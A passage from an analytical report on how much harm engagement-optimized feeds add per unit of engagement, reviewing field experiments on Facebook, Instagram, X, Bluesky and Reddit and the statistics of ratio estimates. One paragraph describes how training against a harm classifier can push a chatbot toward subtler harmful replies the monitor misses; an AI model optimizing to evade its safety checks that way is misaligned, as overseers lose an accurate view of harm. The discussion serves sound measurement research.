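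Northwestern University reports that the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the 2024 election and by nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election, so the larger figure may describe moral outrage alone or come from a different measure. According to Northwestern, the feed's users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, but Kellogg Insight says they underestimated how acceptable others found them. Both report that the feed made these perceptions less accurate and that its users perceived more hostility between the parties.

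The engagement-based feed did not significantly change how much participants posted, liked or shared, which is odd for a feed designed to maximize engagement. People may have read more without reacting more, or the researchers' algorithm may have predicted engagement less well than a company's would. With only 2,000 people divided among three feeds, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a change of a few percent.

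Whatever the reason, this makes a harm-per-gain ratio very unstable. Nearly a quarter of Bluesky posts contained political language, so suppose that political posts made up 24% of the chronological feed and that the engagement-based feed showed 57.3% more of them per hundred posts. If the ranking raised viewing by 20%, each extra post viewed would come with about 1.1 extra political posts, but if it raised viewing by 1%, the figure would be about 14. With no gain, the ratio would be undefined, even though the feed would have increased exposure to political posts.

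### Gain and harm together on Facebook and Instagram

Andrew Guess and colleagues could measure both because Meta cooperated. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), their experiment ran from October to December 2020 with 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 consenting Instagram users. A random sample received chronological feeds while the control group kept the default algorithm. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, and could not censor the findings.

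Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released* reports that participants with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time per day than the average US monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The gain in time spent from ranking was therefore about 26% (1.73 / 1.37 ≈ 1.26). The same account gives the share of several kinds of content and how much each changed under the chronological feed, which is enough to apply the formula above.

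| Facebook content | Share of algorithmic feed | Share of chronological feed | Extra posts of this kind per 100 extra posts viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncivil | 3.2% | 1.8% | +8.4 |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | −4.2 |
| Political | 13.5% | 15.6% | +5.7 |

The last column assumes that the time figures are Facebook's (the Annenberg account doesn't name the platform), that the published shares describe the algorithmic feed, and that posts viewed rose as much as time did. The third assumption matters most. In Kalra's experiment in India, ranking raised time spent by about 54% but posts viewed by only 17%. If posts viewed on Facebook rose half as much as time, the figure for uncivil posts would be about 14 instead of 8.4.

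The table is more reliable on the direction of each effect than on its size. For the same gain in usage, ranking exposed people to more uncivil posts and fewer posts from untrustworthy sources. Ranking reduced the share of political posts in the feed, but people probably saw more of them in total because they spent longer on Facebook. On Instagram, the chronological feed did not lower the share of uncivil posts. If ranking increased viewing there, it added at most 1.6 uncivil posts per hundred extra posts, which is their ordinary share of the feed.

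The result for untrustworthy sources may also depend on when the study ran. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a reply to the Facebook study, points out that the company made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to reduce misinformation about voter fraud. Part of the experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. In ordinary months, ranking could have reduced untrustworthy posts by less, or even increased them.

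The chronological feed did not significantly change political polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes during the three months. Iyer and Schroeder caution against treating this as proof that ranking is harmless. Attitudes that people consider important rarely respond to a short change in one source of information. The participants' friends, politicians and news outlets also still faced the usual algorithm's incentives. The table therefore measures which posts people saw, not how those posts affected them.

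### Turning the ranking on and off at X

Guess and colleagues tested what happens when people lose an algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues also tested what happens when people gain one, in an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a feed and paid them to stay on it. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

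Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed reported 0.14 standard deviations more engagement, and their views on policy and current political news shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For someone who counts that shift as a harm, the average rate is about 0.9 standard deviations of attitude per standard deviation of engagement. This estimate is very imprecise. The 95% interval for the engagement gain runs from 0.03 to 0.25, which alone allows a ratio anywhere from 0.5 to 4.

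Turning the algorithm off, by contrast, hardly changed political attitudes, and engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5% level. A company that tested only removing its algorithm could conclude that the algorithm had no political effect, even though the effect persisted after removal. The Meta experiment tested only removal, which may help explain why it found no change in attitudes.

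Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effect persists because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Participants newly assigned to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. However, participants had chosen their initial setting themselves, so personality differences could also explain part of the asymmetry.

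Using an algorithmic feed can change whom people follow, which also changes the baseline. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each participant's algorithmic and chronological feeds, and conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the algorithmic one. Seven weeks of using the algorithmic feed had a larger effect on the chronological feed, where posts by conservative accounts were 9.0 percentage points more common than among people who had never switched to the algorithmic feed. The 95% interval for the second figure is wide (2.6 to 15.5), and the two can't simply be added because the first is based on classifying posts and the second on classifying accounts. An audit that compares two feeds from the same user counts any such shift as part of the baseline. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their estimates probably understate the algorithm's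 cumulative effect.

### Access to the platforms' data

Some of these audits would be harder to repeat today. Twitter ended free API access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Milli and colleagues had used the Twitter API to collect their baseline. Browser extensions can partly replace the API. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used one to measure active time and attitudes without the platforms' cooperation, but the extension worked only on desktop computers, so it missed activity in mobile apps.

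Calculating the ratio of added harm to added engagement would not require much personal data. Several platforms already keep some users on chronological feeds for long periods, so they have data on both kinds of feed. For each group, a company could release the average and spread of time spent, posts viewed and return visits, and a sample of the posts shown so that outsiders could classify them. Researchers would also need the rules that decide which posts can appear and the dates of any ranking changes, because those dates would reveal episodes like Facebook's emergency measures.

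Researchers can now request such data under European Union law. The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates as very large because 10% of the EU population visits them monthly. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT as the latest additions, made in August 2026. Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to data. For publicly accessible data, they apply to the platform. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, advises researchers in its guide *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether publicly accessible data would be enough. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research center, reports that researchers using this route in its first year encountered stalled requests, inconsistent forms and poor data.

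The more useful route for measuring gain covers non-public data, which the Weizenbaum Institute says includes personalized recommendation histories and internal documentation. National regulators vet the applicants, and Ireland's does much of this work because most of the very large platforms are based there. Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission has so far fined one company, X, under the separate duty to share public data.

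Recommendation histories would show what users were exposed to, and internal documentation could include the engagement gains and other results from a company's own randomized tests. But the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) specify that the research must concern systemic risks in the EU. An applicant would therefore have to explain why studying a risk such as harm to minors requires figures for time spent. Access to records also doesn't let researchers assign users to feeds, so they could calculate harm per unit of engagement gained only for comparisons the company had already chosen to run.

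## Field experiments that reduce harm and record the engagement lost

Researchers outside a platform can't switch its ranking on and off, but they can change a feed before it reaches a user's screen. This lets them measure the tradeoff between harm and engagement in reverse, by removing some of the harm and recording how much engagement is lost.

The result is the engagement lost per unit of harm removed. This is the inverse of the harm-per-gain ratio, so a low result means a high ratio. If hiding ten hostile posts reduces viewing on a platform by one minute, the result is 0.1 minutes per post and the ratio is 10 posts per minute. Such an experiment starts from the company's current feed and reduces harm slightly, so it measures something closer to a marginal rate than to an average rate. However, it does not necessarily reverse the changes the company made. The company may have gained its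 engagement through hundreds of small changes, whereas the researchers remove posts by a single criterion.

### Editing a feed in the browser

For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues built a browser extension that hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. In July 2022 they recruited 742 desktop users in the US, mostly through Twitter ads that did not mention toxicity. For two weeks, the extension only recorded what people saw and did. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic text from 391 randomly chosen users without notifying them of the change.

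Whenever one of these people opened a page, the extension sent the text of each post, comment and reply to the researchers' server. There, a classifier called Detoxify estimated what fraction of human raters would call the text toxic. If the score was above 0.3, the extension hid the item and the next one moved up. This took a median of 0.4 seconds on Twitter, and browsers load posts before the reader reaches them, so the delay was hard to notice. The extension edited pages only after they had loaded, and it sent nothing back to the platform. The ranking algorithms did not seem to adapt, since they kept offering both groups equally toxic posts.

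Hiding posts reduces the number people see even if nobody changes their behavior. To avoid treating this as lost engagement, the researchers counted every item a platform offered, including the hidden ones. They measured active time by tracking when new items loaded, and treated a session as over after three minutes without any. They then compared each person's change since the first two weeks with the change in the control group.

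### One experiment, several prices

The extension hid 6.6% of the content the platforms offered. The average toxicity of what people saw was 73% lower than in the control group, a difference of 0.9 standard deviations. An index of engagement, which combines time, items viewed, reactions, ad views and other activity, fell by 0.054 standard deviations. On Facebook, active time fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, and ad impressions fell by 27%. On Twitter, ad impressions fell by about 6%, significant only at the 10% level.

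| Measure of engagement | Toxicity removed | Engagement lost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index for all three platforms | 0.9 SD | 0.054 SD | 0.06 SD per SD of toxicity |
| Time on Facebook | 73% | 9.2% | 0.13% per 1% of toxicity |
| Ad impressions on Facebook | 73% | 27% | 0.37% per 1% of toxicity |

The 73% is an average over the three platforms, so the Facebook ratios are approximate. The top row makes the loss of engagement look very small, while the bottom row suggests that Facebook would lose a quarter of its ad views. The rows differ mainly because social media use varies widely between people and from day to day. Time on Facebook averaged 14 minutes a day with a standard deviation of 36, so a loss of 1.3 minutes is 9.2% of the average but only 0.04 standard deviations. A company deciding whether to adopt the filter would care about the percentage, because its revenue depends on total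 use. At the 2022 ad prices the researchers cite, the lost impressions on Facebook and Twitter were worth about 1.6 cents per user per day.

With the extension, Facebook users saw 20.1 fewer items a day and Facebook offered them 16.5 fewer, so the extension must have hidden about 3.6. Viewing time therefore fell by about 22 seconds per hidden item, although people spent only about 12 seconds on an average item. Users also loaded between four and five fewer other items for each one hidden. On Twitter, the extension hid nearly 13 items a day, and viewing time fell by less than two seconds per hidden item, which is indistinguishable from zero.

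About 18 of every hundred items that disappeared from Facebook users' screens were hidden by the toxicity filter. In Kalra's experiment in India, which removed personalized ranking altogether, the equivalent figure was 14 toxic posts per hundred. The gap is smaller than one might expect, given that the Facebook filter targeted toxic posts, but the experiments used different classifiers and thresholds, and some of the items hidden on Facebook were only replies attached to a toxic comment.

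These estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the loss of Facebook time is about 0.5 to 2.1 minutes a day. When the researchers allowed for correlation between each person's days in the standard errors, the fall in the overall index was significant only at the 10% level.

The count of posts seen may understate the harm removed. The posts and comments that people in the treatment group wrote were also less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, and other users would have read them. Including those readers' exposure would lower the estimate of engagement lost per unit of harm removed.

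### Where the lost minutes went

People whose feeds the extension filtered spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 related websites where it hid nothing, mostly other social media such as Reddit. The three filtered platforms together lost a little over two minutes a day. Most of the lost time seems to have moved to competitors, where people could run into toxic posts again. A platform probably loses more engagement by filtering alone than it would if its competitors had to filter too, because its users would then have fewer unfiltered sites to move to.

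It is also unclear whether users lost anything they valued. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this in a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, who transcribed two short posts as practice for a paid task. The second post was hateful or profane for some participants and milder for others, with "I hate Mondays", for example, replacing a sentence that named a racial group. About a third of participants opened the comments, although doing so earned them nothing, and those who saw a toxic version were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open them.

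The researchers then asked how much each person would want to be paid to transcribe 100 more posts. If people clicked because they enjoyed toxic posts, they should have accepted less money to read more of them. Instead, those who had seen the hateful post asked for 62 cents more, and the profane post made no difference. This is weak evidence of harm, because the difference was no longer significant once the researchers excluded pilot participants. But neither kind of toxicity lowered the pay people asked for, so their extra clicks are poor evidence that they were better off. In the abstract of their May 2026 revision, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still report the trade-off between toxicity and engagement and add the shift to other platforms, but they no longer mention welfare.

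A later experiment found that filtering can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit and analyzed 664 users. After six weeks, people with filtered feeds scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an index of anxiety and depression symptoms, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. For half of the control group, the extension hid a similar number of posts at random. This had no effect on symptoms, so missing posts alone do not explain the increase.

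The most likely explanation the researchers found for the increase in symptoms is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Even a hostile post can tell people what their friends are arguing about. The increase in symptoms was larger for people who saw more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where communities form around topics.

This surprising result needs replication. Fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled are in the main analysis, although treatment did not affect who dropped out. The experiment also did not record use before the filter started, so the researchers did not try to estimate the engagement lost, in minutes or ads. The results do reveal a problem with measuring the harm side of the ratio, because someone who counted only toxic posts would record a large improvement for the same users whose symptoms got worse. The symptom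 scores also leave out any benefit to the people whom the hidden posts attacked.

### Moving posts instead of hiding them

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used an extension to reorder feeds on X in the summer before the 2024 US election. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. If a post expressed at least four, the extension moved it far down the feed, where people could still find it by scrolling.

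The experiment lasted ten days, including a three-day baseline. The 727 people in this part were in either a treatment group or a control group with unaltered feeds. The treatment group's exposure to the targeted posts was 91.2% lower, and its feelings toward the opposing party became 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group's on a 100-degree scale. The researchers found no significant change in time spent, sessions, reposts or favorites.

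The researchers conclude that any effect on engagement would be small, but their data are also consistent with a substantial one. The repost rate was 38% lower in the treatment group than in the control group (0.46% versus 0.74%), and the favorite rate was 16% lower. The experiment was too small to distinguish differences of this size from chance. The researchers had also told participants to use X every day, which would have kept some of them from using it less.

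In a parallel experiment, the extension added such posts to people's feeds, and their feelings toward the other party cooled by 2.48 degrees. This took about 11 added posts per person per day, compared with 85 demoted posts for the 2.11-degree improvement, so each added post had roughly nine times the effect of each demoted one. The intervals around both effects are wide, and many of the demoted posts may have been too far down the feed for people to see anyway. Still, it would be risky to assume that removing posts would undo the harm measured from adding the same number.

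The largest test of this kind is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray and colleagues ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit. They randomly assigned each person to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition among researchers. A browser extension intercepted the first batch of posts, usually about 50, and sent it to a server that could reorder, delete or add posts. The server took half a second to return every feed, including unaltered ones, so that differences in speed would not affect the results.

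*Uprank Bridging* favored posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also penalized insults, moral outrage and similar features. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, while *Diverse Approval* replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both sides would value. *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets.

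| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
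| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The measure combines how warmly people feel toward each party's voters with how comfortable they are having friends from each party. Only *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had significant effects individually. Taken alone, the gap in warmth between a person's own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, which was significant only at the 10% level.

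Stray and colleagues report that daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. These figures may not describe all five rankers, because they match the separate estimates for the two bridging rankers combined to within 0.001 minutes on every platform. A simple average of the five rankers' own estimates gives smaller changes in the same directions: −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X.

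Each person has only one polarization score, and the rankers changed all three of their feeds at once, so the drop in polarization can't be split among the platforms and compared with the time lost on Facebook or gained on X. The only fair denominator is total time on the three platforms. That fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, which is roughly four seconds a day for each hundredth of a standard deviation by which polarization fell. This loss was also significant only at the 10% level, so the true effect on time could be zero.

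Users did report worse recent experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, on questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something that affected them negatively. *Challenging Stereotypes* and *Add News* account for most of this. Both put posts from unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds, and news can be unpleasant to read. The experiment found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. Knowledge of the news did not improve either, even with *Add News*, whose designers had hoped it would.

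### Why the price varies

Some harmful posts hold people's attention much better than others. In the survey experiment, the hateful post raised the chance of opening the comments by 9.4 percentage points, while the profane one raised it by 2.8 points, a statistically unclear effect. In the toxicity-hiding experiment, engagement fell more among people who had previously seen more toxic posts than the median user. But Piccardi and colleagues found that the posts they demoted attracted no more engagement than moderate political posts, which would help explain why demoting them reduced engagement so little.

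The engagement lost per unit of harm reduced also depends on how much a platform already filters. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Many of them had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to have lower quality scores, especially in politics and health. But they warned that this relationship is hard to infer from the posts users see, because the ranking has already taken both engagement and quality into account. If an algorithm penalizes toxicity, a toxic post needs unusually high predicted engagement to appear at all. Removing the toxic posts that remain therefore loses the most engagement, and a platform that had never filtered anything could expect to lose less for its first reductions in harm.

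Rankers that replaced posts with ones from elsewhere, instead of hiding or demoting them, risked showing people things they had not asked for, which may be why two of these rankers made reported experiences worse. Adding toxicity penalties to *Uprank Bridging* produced a larger fall in polarization and a larger rise in use of X, although the difference in polarization between the two versions was not significant. A company could probably do better than any of these extensions because it can choose from every eligible post instead of the first 50 and retrain its algorithm on what people do next.

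People spent less time on Facebook in both the toxicity-hiding experiment and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, while results for Twitter and X range from a small, statistically unclear loss to a gain. Stray and colleagues take this as a sign that some platforms could help society without hurting their business. For X, the evidence supports them, since four of their five rankers raised its use. But the fifth, *Diverse Approval*, reduced it by about 17%, so improving X without losing use still depends on choosing the right change. Some of the time lost on Facebook may have moved to X, since time on Facebook barely changed among people who had not used X before the experiment.

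### Short-term and long-term prices

According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, companies typically decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks. Two of its examples suggest that tests this short can be wrong about whether a change raises or lowers engagement. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time had fallen 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group without the change.

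Facebook ran a similar comparison in the other direction by giving a random group of users a feed with fewer quality measures in its ranking. The measures that mattered most were those against clickbait and low-quality pages built to show ads. After one month, these users were more active by most metrics, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years, they were less active than other users. A one-month test would have shown that the quality measures reduced engagement, but that loss did not last over two years.

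Workshop participants generally believed that many kinds of quality measure help retain users in the long run. Their evidence is thin by academic standards. The YouTube result and Facebook's two-year result come from books, and the workshop paper does not give the size of the two-year loss. But the participants have seen many unpublished tests, and outsiders have almost no experiments that last as long.

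In the extension experiments, hiding toxic posts reduced engagement by about the same amount throughout the six weeks. This does not contradict YouTube's experience, because its recovery came between three weeks and three months and so may have taken longer than six weeks. If users adjust to a new ranking within about three months, as Stray and colleagues assume, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge lasted long enough to capture a recovery. None of these experiments could show how people who write posts would respond, because altering a few thousand feeds gives them no reason to change what they publish.

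Some changes that reduce harm lose more engagement the longer they run. When Facebook tested a mostly chronological feed in 2018, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 election study, the loss averaged about 20% over three months. Short tests may therefore overstate how much engagement is lost by demoting clickbait and understate how much is lost by giving up engagement-based ranking.

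## Estimating the ratio and its uncertainty

A platform can count minutes and clicks from its logs, but to measure harm it has to judge content, usually by having people or a classifier label a sample. A harm-per-gain ratio therefore includes both labeling errors and the random variation of an experiment, and dividing harm by gain can magnify both.

### Views and severity

In *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?* (Schultz, 2018), the company's vice president of analytics gives a simple formula for harm:

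total impact = views of violating content × impact of violating content per view

For the first factor, Facebook uses *prevalence*, the percentage of content views that are of rule-breaking content. *Understanding the Facebook Community Standards Enforcement Report* (Schultz and Rosen, 2018) explains that reviewers estimate it by labeling a sample of views. Like the feed shares in outside audits, prevalence doesn't reflect a rise in total views, so researchers have to multiply it by total views to get the harm for a ratio. The 2018 sample also left out comments and search results, so a change that moved arguments from posts into comments would have looked like an improvement.

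The second factor is much harder to measure. Schultz says Facebook can't numerically compare the severity of terrorist propaganda with that of child abuse images, and sorts harms into priorities instead. Within a category, measuring prevalence means counting every view as equally harmful, which is doubtful. In the experiment on X described earlier, each hostile post added to a feed changed people's feelings about nine times as much as each one demoted.

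A single harm figure requires severity weights, and the choice of weights can determine whether harm rises or falls. Suppose a ranking change adds ten profane posts and removes one threat per 10,000 views. Harm rises by five units if a threat counts as much as five profane posts, but falls by ten if it counts as much as 20. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how severe a threat is relative to a profane post.

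### Classifier errors

Suppose a classifier flags 70% of harmful chatbot replies and 2% of harmless ones, and that optimization doubles the true share of harmful replies from 1% to 2%. The flagged share rises from 2.68% to 3.36%. False alarms are about as common before optimization as after, so they nearly cancel when one share is subtracted from the other, and the measured rise is 0.68 percentage points instead of 1. In general, if the classifier flags a share t of harmful items and a share f of harmless ones, the measured change is (t − f) times the true change. The estimated ratio of harm to metric gain is too low by the same factor. The measured relative increase is much further off, at 25% instead of 100%, because most of the replies flagged before optimization were false alarms.

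Someone who knows t and f can correct for this if optimization doesn't change them. But suppose training also shifts the model toward subtler harmful replies, of which the classifier flags only 35%. The flagged share then falls from 2.68% to 2.66%, so the measured ratio is slightly negative even though the true amount of harm has doubled.

Optimization can easily cause such a shift. If developers penalize or filter out flagged replies, the harmful replies that remain are mostly ones the classifier misses. Choosing the version of a model with the fewest flagged replies has a milder effect of the same kind, because some versions score well only because the classifier misses their harmful replies. The classifier is a proxy for harm, so Goodhart's law applies to it once anyone optimizes against it.

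The remedy is to have people label random samples of flagged and unflagged items from both the baseline and the optimized system, and to estimate t and f separately for each system. Unflagged items are essential because precision doesn't measure missed violations. Meta publishes its enforcement precision, which *Precision* (Meta, 2025) defines as the percentage of content Meta acted on that broke the rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. A classifier that removed only the hundred most blatant threats on a platform could have perfect precision while missing every other violation.

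Human labels can also change over time. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, because the company had changed its reviewers' training and workflows. In the first half of 2026, violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both platforms, which Meta attributes to real-world events. In a comparison of harm before and after a product launch, either change would look like an effect of the launch. Comparing randomized groups over the same period avoids this, as long as the same reviewers label both groups without knowing which is which.

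Meta has also begun to use AI tools to measure prevalence. It credits language models with finding more of the nudity on Facebook, where nudity prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. That fall may be entirely real, but if the models that remove posts miss the same kinds of posts as those that measure prevalence, measured prevalence will fall further than actual prevalence.

Some harms are hard to label without context, because an insult between friends and a campaign of harassment may use the same words. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Initial Estimate Of Bullying On Platform* (2021) reports a prevalence of 14 to 15 views per 10,000, but the figure covered only cases that Facebook could judge without further information, such as a report from the user.

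### Rare and severe harms

If reviewers label 10,000 views and find no severe harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size). On a service with a billion views a day, that rate would mean 300,000 harmful ones.

Severity weights make the problem worse. Suppose a mild harm occurs in 1% of views and has a weight of 1, while a severe harm occurs in one view per million and has a weight of 10,000. Each then contributes half of the total harm. An estimate from a sample of 10,000 views will be right on average, but about 99% of such samples will contain no severe case and give an estimate of about half the true value. Nearly all the rest will contain one severe case and give an estimate about 50 times the true value.

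Facebook reduces this noise with stratified sampling, in which reviewers check a larger share of the views most likely to contain violations. Suppose software marks 10,000 of a million views as risky, and reviewers check 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the other 990,000. Each violation found among the risky views represents 2 views, and each one found among the rest represents 198. This works well if the software marks most of the harmful views as risky. Otherwise, the estimate depends on a few violations that each represent 198 views. For the rarest harms, it may be better to search for cases deliberately and report them separately from the ratio.

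### Dividing one noisy effect by another

Even with perfect labels, an experiment only estimates the harm and the gain. Suppose a new ranking adds 1.0 hostile posts (standard error 0.4) and 2.0 minutes of use (standard error 1.0) per user per week, and the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. The estimated ratio is 0.5 hostile posts per minute, but its uncertainty is harder to work out.

The statistician Edgar Fieller solved this problem in a series of papers between 1932 and 1954. His method tests every possible ratio r. Write H for the estimated harm and G for the estimated gain. If r is the true ratio, the true value of harm minus r times gain is zero, so H − rG should fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero 95% of the time. The confidence set consists of every r that passes this test:

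(H − rG)² ≤ 1.96² × (s_H² − 2rc + r²s_G²)

Here s_H and s_G are the standard errors of the two estimates, and c is their covariance, which is zero in the example. With small samples, a slightly larger number replaces 1.96. Inserting the example's figures gives 0.158r² − 4r + 0.385 ≤ 0, which holds for r between about 0.10 and 25.

The interval extends so far upward because the gain might be tiny. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.04 to 3.96 minutes, and dividing by a number close to 0.04 produces a very large ratio. The delta method, a common shortcut, does not account for this because it replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation near the estimate. The table shows the results of both methods for the example, using three different standard errors for the gain.

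| Standard error of the gain | Fieller's 95% set | Delta method's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 to 1.2 | 0.04 to 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 to 25 | −0.13 to 1.13 |
| 1.1 | Below −6.3 or above 0.09 | −0.17 to 1.17 |

In the last two rows, the delta method's interval includes zero, even though the harm is significantly above zero. The interval also excludes large ratios that the data can't rule out. In *Ratios*, a practical guide, Franz (2007) finds that the delta method is a very good approximation when the denominator's standard error is small relative to its size. Halving that standard error generally takes four times as many users. In the original example, quadrupling the users would also halve the harm's standard error, to 0.2, and shrink Fieller's interval from 0.10–25 to about 0.26–1.05.

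In the bottom row, the gain is no longer significantly different from zero, and the set is unbounded. The true gain could be slightly positive or slightly negative, so the ratio could be a very large positive or negative number. If the harm is also uncertain enough, the set includes every number, as it does for a harm of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.4 and a gain of 2.0 with a standard error of 1.5. The ratio of 6.5 for Qwen's sales pitches, calculated from a gain of only 0.08 points, almost certainly has an unbounded set too.

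von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, show why on a graph of gain against harm. The ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the estimate, and an ellipse around the estimate represents its uncertainty. Fieller's limits are the slopes of the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse. If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, where gain is zero, the possible lines include a vertical one, whose slope is infinite. If the ellipse contains the origin, a line of any slope passes through it.

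Any method that always gives a finite interval for the ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level, as von Luxburg and Franz explain, citing earlier proofs. This includes the usual bootstrap, which recalculates the ratio on many random resamples of the data. A version that resamples Fieller's test statistic instead can produce unbounded sets and avoids the problem.

Franz warns that reporting a ratio only when its interval is bounded makes the stated confidence level unreliable. This practice also tends to make the published ratios too low when the true gain is small, because the experiments that find a significant gain are mostly those that overestimated it.

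With several training runs, it is better to divide the average harm by the average gain than to average the ratios from each run. If the gains are normally distributed, the ratios have no well-defined average, and one run with a gain near zero can dominate the result.

Covariance between the errors in harm and gain can also change the interval substantially. People who use an app more usually see more hostile posts, so random differences between groups tend to raise or lower measured harm and gain together. With an error correlation of 0.8, the interval in the example narrows from 0.10–25 to 0.26–9.5. Readers can't calculate this interval from the two standard errors alone, so researchers should report the covariance too.

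### Negative ratios

A confidence interval doesn't make a negative ratio any easier to interpret.

| Metric | Harm | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Negative | Better on both |
| Rises | Rises | Positive | Gain at the expense of more harm |
| Falls | Falls | Positive | Less harm at the expense of the metric |
| Falls | Rises | Negative | Worse on both |

The best result, where harm falls and the metric rises, can have the same negative ratio as the worst, where harm rises and the metric falls. Positive ratios are also ambiguous, because a low ratio is better when harm and the metric both rise, but a high ratio is better when both fall.

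Health economists met this problem with the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which divides a treatment's extra cost by its extra health benefit. In a chapter of *Statistical Methods for Cost-Effectiveness Research* (Briggs, 2003), Andrew Willan describes a trial in which adding a drug to standard care for advanced prostate cancer saved about 1,700 Canadian dollars per patient and added about 13 quality-adjusted weeks of life, giving a ratio of −$134 per week. A drug that cost $1,700 more and took away 13 weeks would have had about the same ratio.

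Negative ratios don't rank good results correctly. Willan compares three hypothetical treatments with a standard one. The first adds two years of life and saves $2,000, the second adds four years and saves $4,000, and the third adds four years and saves $2,000. Their ratios, in thousands of dollars per year of life gained, are −1, −1 and −0.5. The second treatment is much better than the first but has the same ratio. The third is better than the first but has a higher ratio, which would normally mean worse value.

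In a letter in JAMA, Siegel, Weinstein and colleagues (1997) recommended leaving out the ratio for any option that is worse than another on both cost and benefit. That works when the signs of the differences in cost and benefit are clear, but often they aren't. Fryback, Siegel and colleagues (1997) agreed later that year, in a reply to Aaron Stinnett and John Mullahy (*The Negative Side of Cost-effectiveness Analysis-Reply*), that a confidence interval does not solve the problem.

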